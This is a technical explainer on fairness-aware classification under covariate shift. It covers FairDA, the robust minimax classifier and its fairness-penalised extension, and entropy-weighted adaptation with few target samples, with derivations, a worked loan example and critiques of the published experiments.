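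Liang and colleagues prove that FairDA achieves demographic parity for the true groups if the second opponent ends up with no information and two conditions hold. The first is that, within each true group, the predicted group is independent of the classifier's representation. They justify this by the use of separate networks, but both networks take the same features as input, so in general there is no reason for it to hold. The second is that predicted groups aren't random, which they write as $P(A=1 \mid \hat{A}=1) \neq P(A=0 \mid \hat{A}=1)$. This is too weak, because if 70% of people belong to group 1, a random guess satisfies it, with 0.7 on one side and 0.3 on the other. Their proof requires $P(A=1 \mid \hat{A}=1) \neq P(A=1 \mid \hat{A}=0)$, which means that people in the two predicted groups differ in their chance of belonging to group 1.

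FairDA also assumes a different kind of shift, in which the groups' proportions may change but the distribution of features within each group, $P(X \mid A)$, stays the same. The loan example violates this assumption because the share of high savers in group 1 falls from 50% to 20%. Savings are also unrelated to group membership in the example's source data, so a predictor of group membership trained there would do no better than guessing.

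In six experiments on four data sets, Liang and colleagues compared FairDA with an ordinary classifier and three methods that also lack group labels. FairDA had the smallest demographic parity gap in five experiments and the smallest true positive rate gap in five. The clearest gain was in predicting reoffending among US defendants aged 24 and over, when only younger defendants had group labels. Compared with the ordinary classifier, FairDA reduced the parity gap between the sexes from 0.128 to 0.050 and the true positive rate gap from 0.137 to 0.042, while accuracy fell from 0.677 to 0.661. Most of the improvement in parity remained without adapting to the target. When Liang and colleagues removed the first opponent and applied the source's group predictor to the target unchanged, the parity gap was 0.062.

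## Training for a known target against worst-case labels

Importance weighting becomes unreliable when a few source cases carry most of the weight. Rezaei and colleagues offer an alternative for a target with known features and group memberships but unknown labels. They set up a game in which one player chooses a predictor and the other, the adversary, chooses target labels that make the predictor's loss as large as possible while still fitting the source data. The best predictor in this game should perform reasonably well under a range of possible target labels.

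### The robust classifier without fairness

The game comes from *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014), which considered accuracy alone. Its classifier outputs a probability for each label and is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. In base 2, a prediction of 50% always has a loss of 1. A prediction of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 if it is right and 6.6 if it is wrong.

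Let $p(x,a)$ be the predictor's probability that a person with features $x$ in group $a$ has the good outcome, and let $q(x,a)$ be the adversary's. With the group attribute included, the game is

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{q\in\Xi}\;\sum_{x,a}P_{\text{target}}(x,a)\bigl[-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

The set $\Xi$ contains the adversary's permitted choices. The developer picks a list of statistics $\phi(x,a)$, such as savings and income, and requires that

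$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[q(X,A)\,\phi(X,A)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[Y\,\phi(X,A)].$$

If savings is on the list, the adversary's labels for the source applicants must give the same total savings among those who repaid as the real labels do. Under covariate shift, the true repayment probabilities meet this condition, apart from sampling error, so the adversary could choose them. The predictor's true log loss on the target therefore can't exceed its loss against the worst labels allowed.

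At the solution, both players choose the same probabilities, the most uncertain ones on the target that still satisfy the constraint. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$P_{\text{target}}(x,a)\log\frac{1-q}{q}+P_{\text{source}}(x,a)\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)=0,$$

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{P_{\text{source}}(x,a)}{P_{\text{target}}(x,a)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,a).$$

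Without the ratio, this is ordinary logistic regression. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight, and it multiplies a person's score instead of a training case's loss. Where the source has few cases compared with the target, the ratio is close to zero, so the prediction is close to 50%. Where the source has many cases and the target few, the prediction can be nearly certain. The developer fits $\theta$ to unweighted source averages, so no single source case gets a large weight.

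Liu and Ziebart prove that importance weighting is a special case of the same game, in which the developer assumes that weighted source averages hold exactly on the target and uses them to constrain the adversary.

The robust classifier can also make predictions where support overlap fails. If the source has no low savers from group 1, the ratio for them is zero and their predicted chance of repaying is 0.5. Treating 0.5 as their actual repayment rate gives the original loan rule a true positive rate of $0.16/(0.16+0.40)$, about 0.29, in group 1. The weighted estimator gave 1, and we can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth. The 0.5 reflects a lack of information about these people, so the true positive rate calculated from it isn't a measurement, even though it looks like one.

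### How the choice of statistics matters

In the loan example, let the only statistic be savings, coded as $+1$ for high and $-1$ for low. Its average over all source applicants, with those who don't repay counted as zero, is $0.5\times0.8-0.5\times0.2=0.3$. The source-to-target ratio is 1 for everyone in group 0, 2.5 for group 1's high savers and 0.625 for its low savers. Matching the average of 0.3 requires $\theta\approx1.25$, which gives the following predictions.

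| | True chance of repaying | Robust prediction, one statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high savers | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Group 0, low savers | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Group 1, high savers | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Group 1, low savers | 0.2 | 0.31 |

The classifier's predictions are too confident for group 1's high savers, who are rare in the target, and not confident enough for its low savers, who are common there. If the developer uses a separate statistic for each of the four kinds of applicant, the adversary has to match each kind's repayment rate, and every prediction equals the true probability. Liu and Ziebart therefore recommend choosing statistics that keep the model from shifting its certainty towards cases that are rare in the target. The features in this method determine how freely the adversary can choose labels, rather than how the model extrapolates, as they do in ordinary logistic regression.

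Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier on four data sets, with 50 random biased source samples from each. The table gives the average log loss on unbiased target samples. The figures come from their reply to reviewers, which the NIPS conference published with the reviews.

| Task | Logistic regression | Weighted logistic regression | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a mushroom poisonous? | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
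| Is a car acceptable? | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Did X win at tic-tac-toe? | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Is a nursery applicant recommended? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

On the first three tasks, the two standard methods did worse than predicting 50% for everyone, which would score 1. The robust classifier beat that score on all four tasks, but only narrowly on two. One reviewer complained about this, and the authors replied that a real system needs a predictor that can output "I don't know". On the nursery data, the patterns in the source carried over to the target, and the robust classifier lost accuracy by not relying on them.

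This kind of caution also affects fairness. Memarrast (2023), one of Rezaei's co-authors, points out in the thesis *Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning* that a predictor can be trivially fair by flipping coins. A robust classifier whose predictions are close to 50% in both groups behaves partly like a coin flip, so a small fairness gap means little unless the error is also low.

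### Adding the fairness penalty

Rezaei and colleagues add a penalty for unequal true positive rates and a second constraint on the adversary:

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{q\in\Xi\cap\Gamma}\;\sum_{x,a}P_{\text{target}}(x,a)\bigl[-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)\bigr]+\mu D,$$

$$D=\frac{1}{\tilde g_1}\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x,1)\,q(x,1)\,p(x,1)-\frac{1}{\tilde g_0}\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x,0)\,q(x,0)\,p(x,0).$$

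$D$ is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities among people with the good outcome. It equals the true positive rate gap if the lender grants each loan at random with the applicant's predicted probability. The weight $\mu$ can be positive or negative, depending on which group has the higher rate.

Calculating $D$ requires target labels, which the developer doesn't have. Using the predictor's own probabilities as labels would make the calculation circular, because the people it rated likely to repay would by definition be the ones who repay. The adversary's labels must at least agree with the source statistics.

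The second constraint, $\Gamma$, fixes the share of the target population that is in group $k$ and has the good outcome:

$$\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x,k)\,q(x,k)=\tilde g_k,\qquad k\in\{0,1\}.$$

These shares are the denominators of the two true positive rates. If the adversary could change them, it could alter a group's rate just by assigning the good outcome to more or fewer of the group's members. Since the true shares are unknown, Rezaei and colleagues estimate them by first running the robust classifier without the penalty and adding up its predictions in each group.

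With $f_1=1/\tilde g_1$, $f_0=-1/\tilde g_0$ and a multiplier $\lambda_a$ for each group's share, the solution satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{P_{\text{source}}(x,a)}{P_{\text{target}}(x,a)}\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)+\lambda_a+\mu f_a\,p,$$

$$q=\frac{p}{1-\mu f_a\,p(1-p)}.$$

The predictor's probabilities $p$ no longer match the adversary's probabilities $q$. In the group where $\mu f_a$ is positive, $p$ is below $q$, and in the other group it is above $q$. Because $q$ can't exceed 1, $p$ can't exceed $1/(\mu f_a)$ when $\mu f_a$ is greater than 1. For example, if $\mu f_a=2$ for the favoured group, nobody in that group can get a predicted probability above 0.5, however good their record.

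In the loan example, suppose there is a statistic for each kind of applicant, so that $q$ equals the true chance of repaying. Before the penalty, the average predicted probability among repayers is 0.68 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1. With $\mu\approx-0.19$, both averages become 0.57. Group 0's predictions fall to 0.66 for high savers and 0.18 for low savers, while group 1's rise to 0.89 for high savers and 0.24 for low savers.

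If the lender grants loans at random with these probabilities, the groups have equal true positive rates, and overall accuracy is about 0.66, compared with 0.74 for the better of the two repairs calculated earlier. But if the lender accepts everyone with a probability above 0.5, it makes the same decisions as before, and the gap stays at 0.3. With many continuous features the contrast is smaller, because changes in probability move some people across the cutoff. Even so, equal average probabilities don't guarantee equal rates of decisions.

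### The training loop

The developer trains the classifier as follows.

1. Estimate the source-to-target density ratio for each case.
2. Fit the robust classifier without the fairness penalty, and use its predictions on the target to set $\tilde g_0$ and $\tilde g_1$.
3. Choose a trial value of $\mu$.
4. Find $p$ for each case. It appears on both sides of its equation, so this takes a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range containing the answer. Then calculate $q$ from $p$.
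5. Adjust $\theta$ to bring the adversary's source averages closer to the labelled ones, and adjust $\lambda$ to bring its group shares on the target closer to $\tilde g_0$ and $\tilde g_1$. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until both sets of multipliers settle.
6. Calculate $D$ on the target. If it is close enough to zero, stop. Otherwise, use a second binary search to choose a new $\mu$ and return to step 4.

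For a fixed $\mu$, finding $\theta$ and $\lambda$ is a convex problem, so gradual adjustment leads to a global optimum. The updates to $\theta$ use source labels. The updates to $\lambda$ need no labels, but they need the whole target sample because they depend on group totals.

The search over $\mu$ assumes that $D$ moves in one direction as $\mu$ increases, at least near the point where $D$ is zero. This is certain if the adversary's labels stay fixed, because a larger $\mu$ then lowers every prediction in group 1 and raises every prediction in group 0. But the labels can change with $\mu$, which changes who counts in each true positive rate. Rezaei and colleagues call the assumption mild, provided that the constraints leave the adversary little freedom. If the constraints use only a few coarse statistics, the adversary has more freedom, and $D$ may be zero at several values of $\mu$ or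 at none in the range searched.

Demographic parity is simpler because it needs no labels, so there is nothing to estimate in step 2 and no need for $\Gamma$. The penalty becomes the difference between two averages of $p$, in which $q$ doesn't appear:

$$D_{\text{parity}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[p\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[p\mid A=0].$$

Since this is linear in $p$, $\mu$ becomes an ordinary multiplier. The solution has the same form as the fair logistic classifier in *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (2019), an earlier method for a single population, except that the developer now imposes parity on the target. The developer still needs the adversary to limit the log loss. Equalised odds instead adds a second penalty, for false positive rates, with its own constraint on group shares.

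### Experiments on constructed shifts

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method for equal opportunity on four standard data sets and created the shift themselves. They calculated the first principal component of the features and group attribute, which is the weighted combination that varies most from person to person. They then drew 40% of the people as the source, favouring those near a chosen point on this component, and another 40% from the remainder as the target. The chance of selection depended only on features and group, so covariate shift holds by construction.

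Huang, Smola and colleagues had used the same component to bias training samples in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, centring their sampling curve between the lowest value and the mean. Rezaei's team centred the target's curve on the mean, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the source's curve $\alpha$ above the mean, with standard deviation $\sigma/\beta$. They used three strengths of shift, $(\alpha,\beta)=(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1.5,3)$.

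The samples didn't follow these curves closely, because each was a large part of a small data set, drawn without replacement. The table's last two columns give the mean and standard deviation that Memarrast reports for the component in the samples at the strongest setting.

| Data set | Label | People | Features | Groups | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 6,167 | 10 | Race | 0.48 (0.80) | −0.53 (0.44) |
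| German | Good or bad credit | 1,000 | 20 | Sex | 0.96 (0.89) | −0.85 (0.48) |
| Drug | Type of drug user | 1,885 | 11 | Race | 1.33 (0.73) | −0.90 (1.18) |
| Arrhythmia | Irregular heartbeat | 452 | 279 | Sex | 1.21 (1.79) | −1.27 (4.05) |

The source was meant to be a third as wide as the target, but in the COMPAS and German data it was nearly twice as wide. The same settings also put the source and target means almost four target standard deviations apart in the German data but only 0.6 apart in Arrhythmia.

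Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with six others. Four were ordinary logistic regression and the fair logistic regression from *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification*, each with and without importance weights. The other two were Liu and Ziebart's robust classifier and the correction of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions to equalise true positive rates. Of these, only the weighted fair regression accounts for both shift and fairness. Rezaei and colleagues repeated each setting ten times. They had no target labels to tune on, so they set the regularisation as if there were no shift.

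Their method had the smallest average gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 settings according to the preprint, and in 11 according to the published paper. On the German data, its gap was the smallest at all three shift strengths, and its error was competitive. As the shift increased, the gap widened for every other method except the robust classifier without a fairness penalty, so some of the stability on this data probably comes from cautious predictions. On the Drug data, the published results show that their method had a larger gap than Hardt's correction did when there was almost no shift, but the smallest gap and the lowest error under strong shift.

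The COMPAS results provide little evidence about the penalty's effect. Under the larger shifts, the search gave a $\mu$ close to zero because the constructed shift happened to make the classifier fairer. The robust classifier and the fair logistic regression therefore did about as well as the method with the penalty.

On the Arrhythmia data set, the new method had the smallest gap and slightly higher error, but each target sample contained only about 180 people. Suppose that half of them had the positive label, split evenly between the sexes, and that a perfectly fair classifier had a 70% chance of identifying each of them. With about 45 such people of each sex, chance alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.08. Some of this noise cancels in comparisons because all the methods were tested on the same samples, but small differences between methods on this data set aren't strong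 evidence.

### Dependence on the density ratio

The source-to-target ratio multiplies the score directly, so errors in the ratio can change predictions substantially. If the correct probability is 0.8 (log-odds of 1.39), doubling the ratio with $\theta$ unchanged raises the probability to 0.94, and halving the ratio lowers it to 0.67. Refitting $\theta$ removes an error common to all cases, but not errors that differ between kinds of people.

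Rezaei and colleagues estimated the densities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. They used only the first two principal components because this technique works poorly with many features. The choice suits their experiments because they created the shift along the first component. In real data, the features that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that shift. If savings contributed little to the first two components, a large fall in group 1's savings would barely change the estimated ratio, and the method would treat the new region like the old one.

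Even under these favourable conditions, the preprint reported that results on the Drug data were highly sensitive to the density estimates when the shift was weaker. Two components worked much better there than one. To limit extreme ratios, the preprint added a small constant to each density, whereas the published version capped the ratio at 10 and, for three of the data sets, set a minimum of 0.01 or 0.1.

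In the preprint, the method had the lowest error on COMPAS as the shift increased, but in the published version its error was higher than that of two competitors. The two versions handled the ratios differently, though this may not fully explain the change in results. Still, a developer should try several density estimates before relying on the method's accuracy. The method also did poorly in a later comparison with few unlabelled target cases.

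### What "robust" covers

The guarantee covers unknown labels, but strictly it bounds only log loss. The adversary maximises log loss plus $\mu D$ rather than searching for the labels that make the predictor most unfair. Training brings $D$ to zero for the adversary's final choice of labels, but other labels that satisfy the same constraints can still leave a gap.

In the loan example with savings as the only statistic, the first-stage classifier predicts that 44% of group 1 would repay in the target, but the true figure is 32%. Measured with its predicted labels, the original rule has a true positive rate of 0.78 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1, a gap of 0.34, when the true gap is 0.30. A lender that closed this apparent gap by accepting fewer of group 0's high savers would overcorrect and leave group 0 with the lower true positive rate, 0.45 against 0.50 in group 1.

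The wrong share also undermines the guarantee on log loss. Once $\Gamma$ requires that 44% of group 1 repay, the adversary can no longer choose the true probabilities, so the worst-case log loss may be lower than the true log loss. The first stage tends to get the share wrong wherever source data are thin, because it moves predictions towards 50%.

A change in repayment behaviour usually falls outside the guarantee as well. If group 1's low savers repay with probability 0.05 in the target, the same behaviour in the source would have given a savings statistic of 0.3375, not 0.3. Even this one coarse statistic therefore prevents the adversary from choosing those labels, and adding more statistics restricts its options further.

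The method also does not protect against an unknown feature distribution. It trains for the target sample the lender holds, so if next year's applicants have different savings, the lender has to estimate the ratios and train again. Liu and Ziebart contrast their method with earlier minimax methods for covariate shift, which treated the target distribution as the unknown. Their 2017 paper, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, later extended the approach beyond log loss.

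In *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021), the developer estimates how likely each kind of person was to enter the training data, and the adversary instead chooses the true probabilities, within an allowed error of those estimates. The predictor must satisfy the fairness constraint under the worst such choice. This guards against errors in the selection probabilities, which determine the importance weights, whereas Rezaei and colleagues treat their estimated density ratio as correct.

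## Training with few unlabelled target samples

A lender that has just opened in a new region may have only 50 applications from there. Importance weighting and the robust classifier of Rezaei and colleagues both depend on a density ratio, which is estimated poorly from so few cases. Havaldar and colleagues designed a method for this situation. They train a neural network on labelled source data and use the few target cases to make its predictions more confident where the source has little data, and to bring the two protected groups closer together in its internal representation.

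### Three terms in one objective

The network has two parts. An encoder turns a person's features into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier turns the representation into $p(x)$, the predicted probability of the good outcome. The group attribute isn't an input, but the developer needs it for the target cases during training. With $n$ source cases and $m$ target cases, training minimises

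$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{source}}\text{loss}_i+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in\text{target}}e^{-v(x_j)}H(x_j)+\lambda_2 W.$$

The first term is the log loss on the source labels.

In the second term, $H(x)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a prediction, which measures its uncertainty. In base 2, a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1, and a prediction of 1% or 99% has an entropy of 0.08. $v(x)$ estimates how common people with features $x$ are in the source relative to the target. Target cases that are rare in the source therefore get a weight near 1, and those that are common there get a weight near 0 because the source labels already provide guidance for them.

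The third term is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' target representations. It is based on the way of moving one group's points onto the other's that minimises squared distance, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It requires no labels.

Havaldar and colleagues train on the source loss alone for 15 passes through the data, then on all three loss terms for another 35. The entropy term rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right, so the network needs to predict reasonably well before they add this term.

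### From target loss to entropy

The entropy term comes from an upper bound on the target loss. Let $\rho(x)=P_{\text{source}}(x)/P_{\text{target}}(x)$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the expected log loss for people with features $x$:

$$\ell(x)=-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x).$$

The target loss $R_{\text{target}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the target. The source loss is its average over the source, which equals the target average of $\rho\,\ell$. Subtracting one from the other gives

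$$R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{source}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[(1-\rho)\,\ell].$$

Next, $1-\rho$ never exceeds $e^{-\rho}$, and $\ell$ is never negative, so

$$R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{source}}\le\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[e^{-\rho}\,\ell].$$

Finally, suppose that the true probability of each label is at most $\varepsilon$ times the predicted one. Replacing $P(y\mid x)$ by $\varepsilon\,p(y\mid x)$ in the formula for $\ell$ shows that $\ell\le\varepsilon H$, and therefore

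$$R_{\text{target}}\le R_{\text{source}}+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[e^{-\rho}H].$$

The published proof replaces $\ell$ by $\varepsilon H$ before introducing $e^{-\rho}$, while $\ell$ is still multiplied by $1-\rho$. This step fails wherever $\rho$ is greater than 1, because $1-\rho$ is then negative and multiplying by it reverses the inequality. Introducing $e^{-\rho}$ first repairs the proof and gives the same result.

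The bound is loose even for a perfect model. In the loan example, high savers fall from 50% of applicants in the source to 35% in the target, so $\rho$ is 1.43 for them and 0.77 for low savers. A model that predicts the true chances of 0.8 and 0.2 has a target loss of 0.72 bits, but the bound is 1.00, the same as the loss from predicting 50% for everyone. Most of the slack comes from the second step. Where source and target are equally dense, $1-\rho$ is 0 while $e^{-\rho}$ is 0.37.

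The proof also requires $P(Y\mid X)$ to be the same in both populations, because it uses the same $\ell(x)$ for both. Havaldar and colleagues assume only that $P(Y\mid X,A)$ is the same, which isn't enough because a change in the mix of groups can still change $P(Y\mid X)$. The proof works if $\rho$ and $\ell$ depend on both features and group, but then $\varepsilon$ must hold for each group separately. In the earlier example, where low savers repay with probability 0.1 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, a model that predicts 0.2 for all of them is exactly right on average in the source, but its $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.5 because of group 1.

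### When the model is confidently wrong

If someone's true chance of repaying is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is at least 50. For that person the inequality $\ell\le\varepsilon H$ is still fairly tight, with an expected loss of 3.3 bits and a limit of 4.0. But the same factor of 50 applies to everyone else, so an applicant with a prediction of 0.5 has a limit of 50 bits, even though their loss is exactly 1 bit whether or not they repay.

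Training can make such errors worse while the objective improves. If the prediction of 0.01 moves to 0.001, its entropy falls from 0.08 to 0.01, but the expected loss rises from 3.3 to 5.0 bits and $\varepsilon$ grows to 500. The developer can't detect this without target labels.

In the training objective, the constant $\lambda_1$ replaces $\varepsilon$. Since probabilities sum to 1, $\varepsilon$ is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the model is exactly right. Havaldar and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 on one data set and to between 0.005 and 0.1 on three others. The theorem therefore explains the form of the objective but doesn't guarantee that the trained model's target loss is below the objective's value.

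They checked how large $\varepsilon$ might be by training one classifier on source data and another on target data, then comparing their predictions on validation cases. In each comparison, at most four cases had a ratio above 5. However, the validation cases came from the source population, where a model trained on source data is least likely to be confidently wrong.

The danger is well known in test-time adaptation, where a developer updates a trained model on the unlabelled cases it encounters in use. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) gives an example with two classes and normally distributed features, where minimising entropy moves an initially optimal classifier far from the optimum. It proposes matching the distribution of entropies on the target to that on the source. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*,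 studied the failure in medical images. A shift can make the representations of two classes merge on one side of the decision boundary, and minimising entropy then tightens the merged cluster until the model predicts the same class for everyone. They prevent this by giving each predicted class equal influence on the entropy loss.

Such a collapse is easy to miss in fairness research, because a classifier that gives everyone the same decision satisfies equalised odds exactly. Havaldar and colleagues saw a near-collapse when they removed the density weights on one data set. The equalised odds gap fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the error rose from about 35% to 46%, little better than guessing.

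### The weight network

A second, smaller network calculates $v$ from the representation. Training adjusts it to raise the objective while the main network lowers it, so it tends to give the largest weights to the target cases with the most uncertain predictions. Two constraints limit it:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in\text{target}}v(x_j)=1,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{source}}\frac{1}{v(x_i)}=1.$$

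The true ratio $\rho$ satisfies both constraints, apart from sampling error, because its average over the target is the source's total probability, which is 1, and the average of its inverse over the source is the target's total probability, also 1. Since $\rho$ is permitted, the maximum of the entropy term is at least its value at $\rho$, so the bound still holds.

However, the constraints don't identify the true ratio, because setting $v=1$ for everyone, as if there were no shift, also always satisfies them. In the loan example, these are the only two solutions. The weight network learns the true ratio if predictions are equally uncertain for high and low savers, but it learns $v=1$ if the prediction entropy for high savers is more than about 1.4 times that for low savers. With more kinds of applicant, there are many more solutions.

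Havaldar and colleagues also prove that the sampling error of their objective doesn't depend on the variance of the importance weights, since $e^{-v}$ can't exceed 1. This is an advantage over importance weighting, but the objective is an upper bound on the target loss and may be far from that loss even when it is estimated precisely. The guarantee is also weak for 50 target cases. At 95% confidence and with $\lambda_1=1$, one term of the margin of error alone is 0.63, for losses that the theorem assumes lie between 0 and 1.

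### Matching groups when base rates differ

If the two groups' representations have the same distribution on the target, any classifier that uses them accepts both groups at the same rate. The Wasserstein term therefore promotes demographic parity. Havaldar and colleagues evaluate their method by equalised odds, which can conflict with demographic parity.

Suppose that a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in both groups. If a share $\pi_a$ of group $a$ has the good outcome, the group's acceptance rate is $\pi_a t+(1-\pi_a)f$, and the difference between the groups is

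$$(\pi_0-\pi_1)(t-f).$$

In the loan example's target population, 50% of group 0 and 32% of group 1 would repay. With these base rates, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds can accept both groups at the same rate, as perfect matching requires, only if $t=f$. It would then be useless, because repayers would be no more likely to get a loan than defaulters.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains that equalised odds follows if, among people with the same label, the representation has the same distribution in both groups. But to match repayers with repayers in the new region, the lender would need to know who repays. Havaldar and colleagues match whole groups because that requires no labels. This can reduce both kinds of gap when base rates are similar. When base rates differ, a small $\lambda_2$ limits the conflict.

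On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000, the entropy term improved equalised odds more than the matching term did. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 1, with $\lambda_2$ fixed at 0.01, reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.131 to 0.075 and the error from 23.8% to 14.8%. Raising $\lambda_2$ from 0 to 0.01, with $\lambda_1$ fixed at 1, reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.075. With $\lambda_2=1$, the gap rose to 0.093 and the error to 42%.

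### When only one group changes

Under asymmetric covariate shift, the distribution of features changes in one group only:

$$P_{\text{target}}(x\mid A=1)\neq P_{\text{source}}(x\mid A=1),$$
$$P_{\text{target}}(x\mid A=0)=P_{\text{source}}(x\mid A=0),$$

while $P(Y\mid X,A)$ stays the same. The loan example has this form. Havaldar and colleagues give the example of predicting clicks on advertisements. Small businesses advertise less than large ones, so the training data cover their advertisements less well, and their features shift more when the model is in use.

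Matching groups on the target while training on source labels can fail badly. Suppose group 0's credit scores run from 60 to 80 in both populations, while group 1's run from 20 to 40 in the source and from 0 to 20 in the target. The encoder can match the groups on the target by giving scores of 0 to 20 the same representations as scores of 60 to 80. All the labelled cases with those representations come from group 0. If 90% of those cases repaid, the classifier will predict a 90% chance of repayment for group 1's target applicants, even if only 20% of those applicants would repay. The source loss doesn't penalise this error, because no source applicant has a score below 20.

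The entropy term may help if the first stage of training leaves the model with low predictions for these applicants. To move from 10% to 90%, their predictions would have to pass through 50%, where entropy is highest, so the term resists the move. But once they reach 90%, it pushes them higher.

To test the term's effect, Havaldar and colleagues shifted only one group and trained with and without the term. On the Drug data, the term reduced the error from 35.9% to 31.9% and the equalised odds gap from 0.076 to 0.006. It made little difference on Arrhythmia, where the error fell from 28.6% to 27.6% and the gap from 0.080 to 0.071.

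### Results with 50 target cases

The main experiments use four data sets: these two, a sample of Adult, and Communities and Crime. The task in Communities and Crime is to predict whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime. Havaldar and colleagues created the shift by sampling on the first principal component of the features. They drew 40% of each data set as the target but trained with only 50 unlabelled cases from that target. The table gives averages over 50 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

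| Data set | Size | Groups | Error (%) | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,213 | Sex | 15 (1.3) | 0.075 (0.030) |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | Sex | 30 (3.5) | 0.077 (0.036) |
| Communities and Crime | 2,185 | Majority white or not | 35 (3.7) | 0.328 (0.073) |
| Drug | 1,885 | Race | 33 (0.1) | 0.002 (0.004) |

The comparison included an ordinary neural network and adversarial debiasing, which trains an opponent to detect the group from the model's representation. It also included a method by Mandal and colleagues that guards against the worst reweighting of the source data. Two importance-weighting methods, KLIEP and LSIF, estimate the density ratio directly, and Havaldar and colleagues added the same Wasserstein term to both. Another baseline only recalculated the network's normalisation statistics from the target cases. The next table shows the results on Adult, where fairness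 is measured by the difference in accuracy between men and women.

| Method | Error (%) | Accuracy difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Worst-case reweighting | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| Worst-case labels with fairness penalty | 33.6 | 11.9 |
| Recalculated normalisation | 63.4 | 11.1 |
| KLIEP weights | 20.8 | 4.4 |
| LSIF weights | 19.4 | 6.7 |
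| Weighted entropy with matching | 14.8 | 3.0 |

The new method did best on both measures, except on Arrhythmia and Communities, where its error was slightly higher than that of the most accurate competitor but its equalised odds gap was smaller. It again did well overall under asymmetric shift, although the ordinary network and adversarial debiasing were about as good on Communities when group 0 shifted.

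On the Drug dataset, the variance of the error was up to 20 to 40 times as high for the two importance-weighting methods as for the new method. Havaldar and colleagues attribute this to the instability of weights estimated from few cases. That is plausible, but the new method's results on Drug are suspiciously stable. Their standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points is equivalent to about one person in a target population of some 750. Together with a gap of 0.002, this is what we would expect if the classifier gave almost everyone the same decision, which could be checked from its rate of positive decisions.

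### Why the robust method did worse here

The method of Rezaei and colleagues did consistently worse in these experiments, although it had the smallest true positive rate gap in 10 of 12 settings in its own preprint. The two papers share only the Arrhythmia and Drug datasets, but the differences in how they ran the tests matter more than the differences in data.

Rezaei and colleagues used the whole target sample, between about 180 and 2,500 people, to estimate densities. With 50 cases, the same technique gives a much rougher estimate. When Havaldar and colleagues supplied more target cases on the Adult dataset, the robust method's error fell, but it still performed worse than their own method.

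The two groups also created the shift differently. Rezaei and colleagues drew source and target using two overlapping normal curves. Havaldar and colleagues drew the target with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma c}$, where $c$ is a person's position on the principal component, and set $\gamma$ to 10 in the main experiments. At that setting, a person one unit higher on the component is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn first. Because the target contains 40% of the people, this is close to putting the top 40% in the target and the rest in the source, so support overlap nearly fails.

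In that situation, the robust method's predictions stay close to 50%. This hurts accuracy if source patterns carry over to the target, as they evidently did on Adult, where an ordinary network with no adaptation had an error of only 17.7%. The entropy method instead makes predictions in sparse regions more confident, which helps if the source patterns hold there and does harm otherwise.

The papers also differ in their fairness measure, as Rezaei and colleagues trained and tested for equal true positive rates, while Havaldar and colleagues measured equalised odds. Havaldar and colleagues' results show that the robust method is a poor choice when there are 50 target cases and source and target barely overlap, but they don't contradict its success with larger samples and more overlap.

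### Fairness in recent test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation is now a large field, but it mainly addresses problems other than fairness. Its most widely studied setting covers corrupted inputs, changes of sensor and variations in style, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). Even its work on fairness or bias may not concern error rates across groups of people. For example, *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) balances the visual evidence that different classes of image share, and *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) reduces toxic and biased content in generated text.

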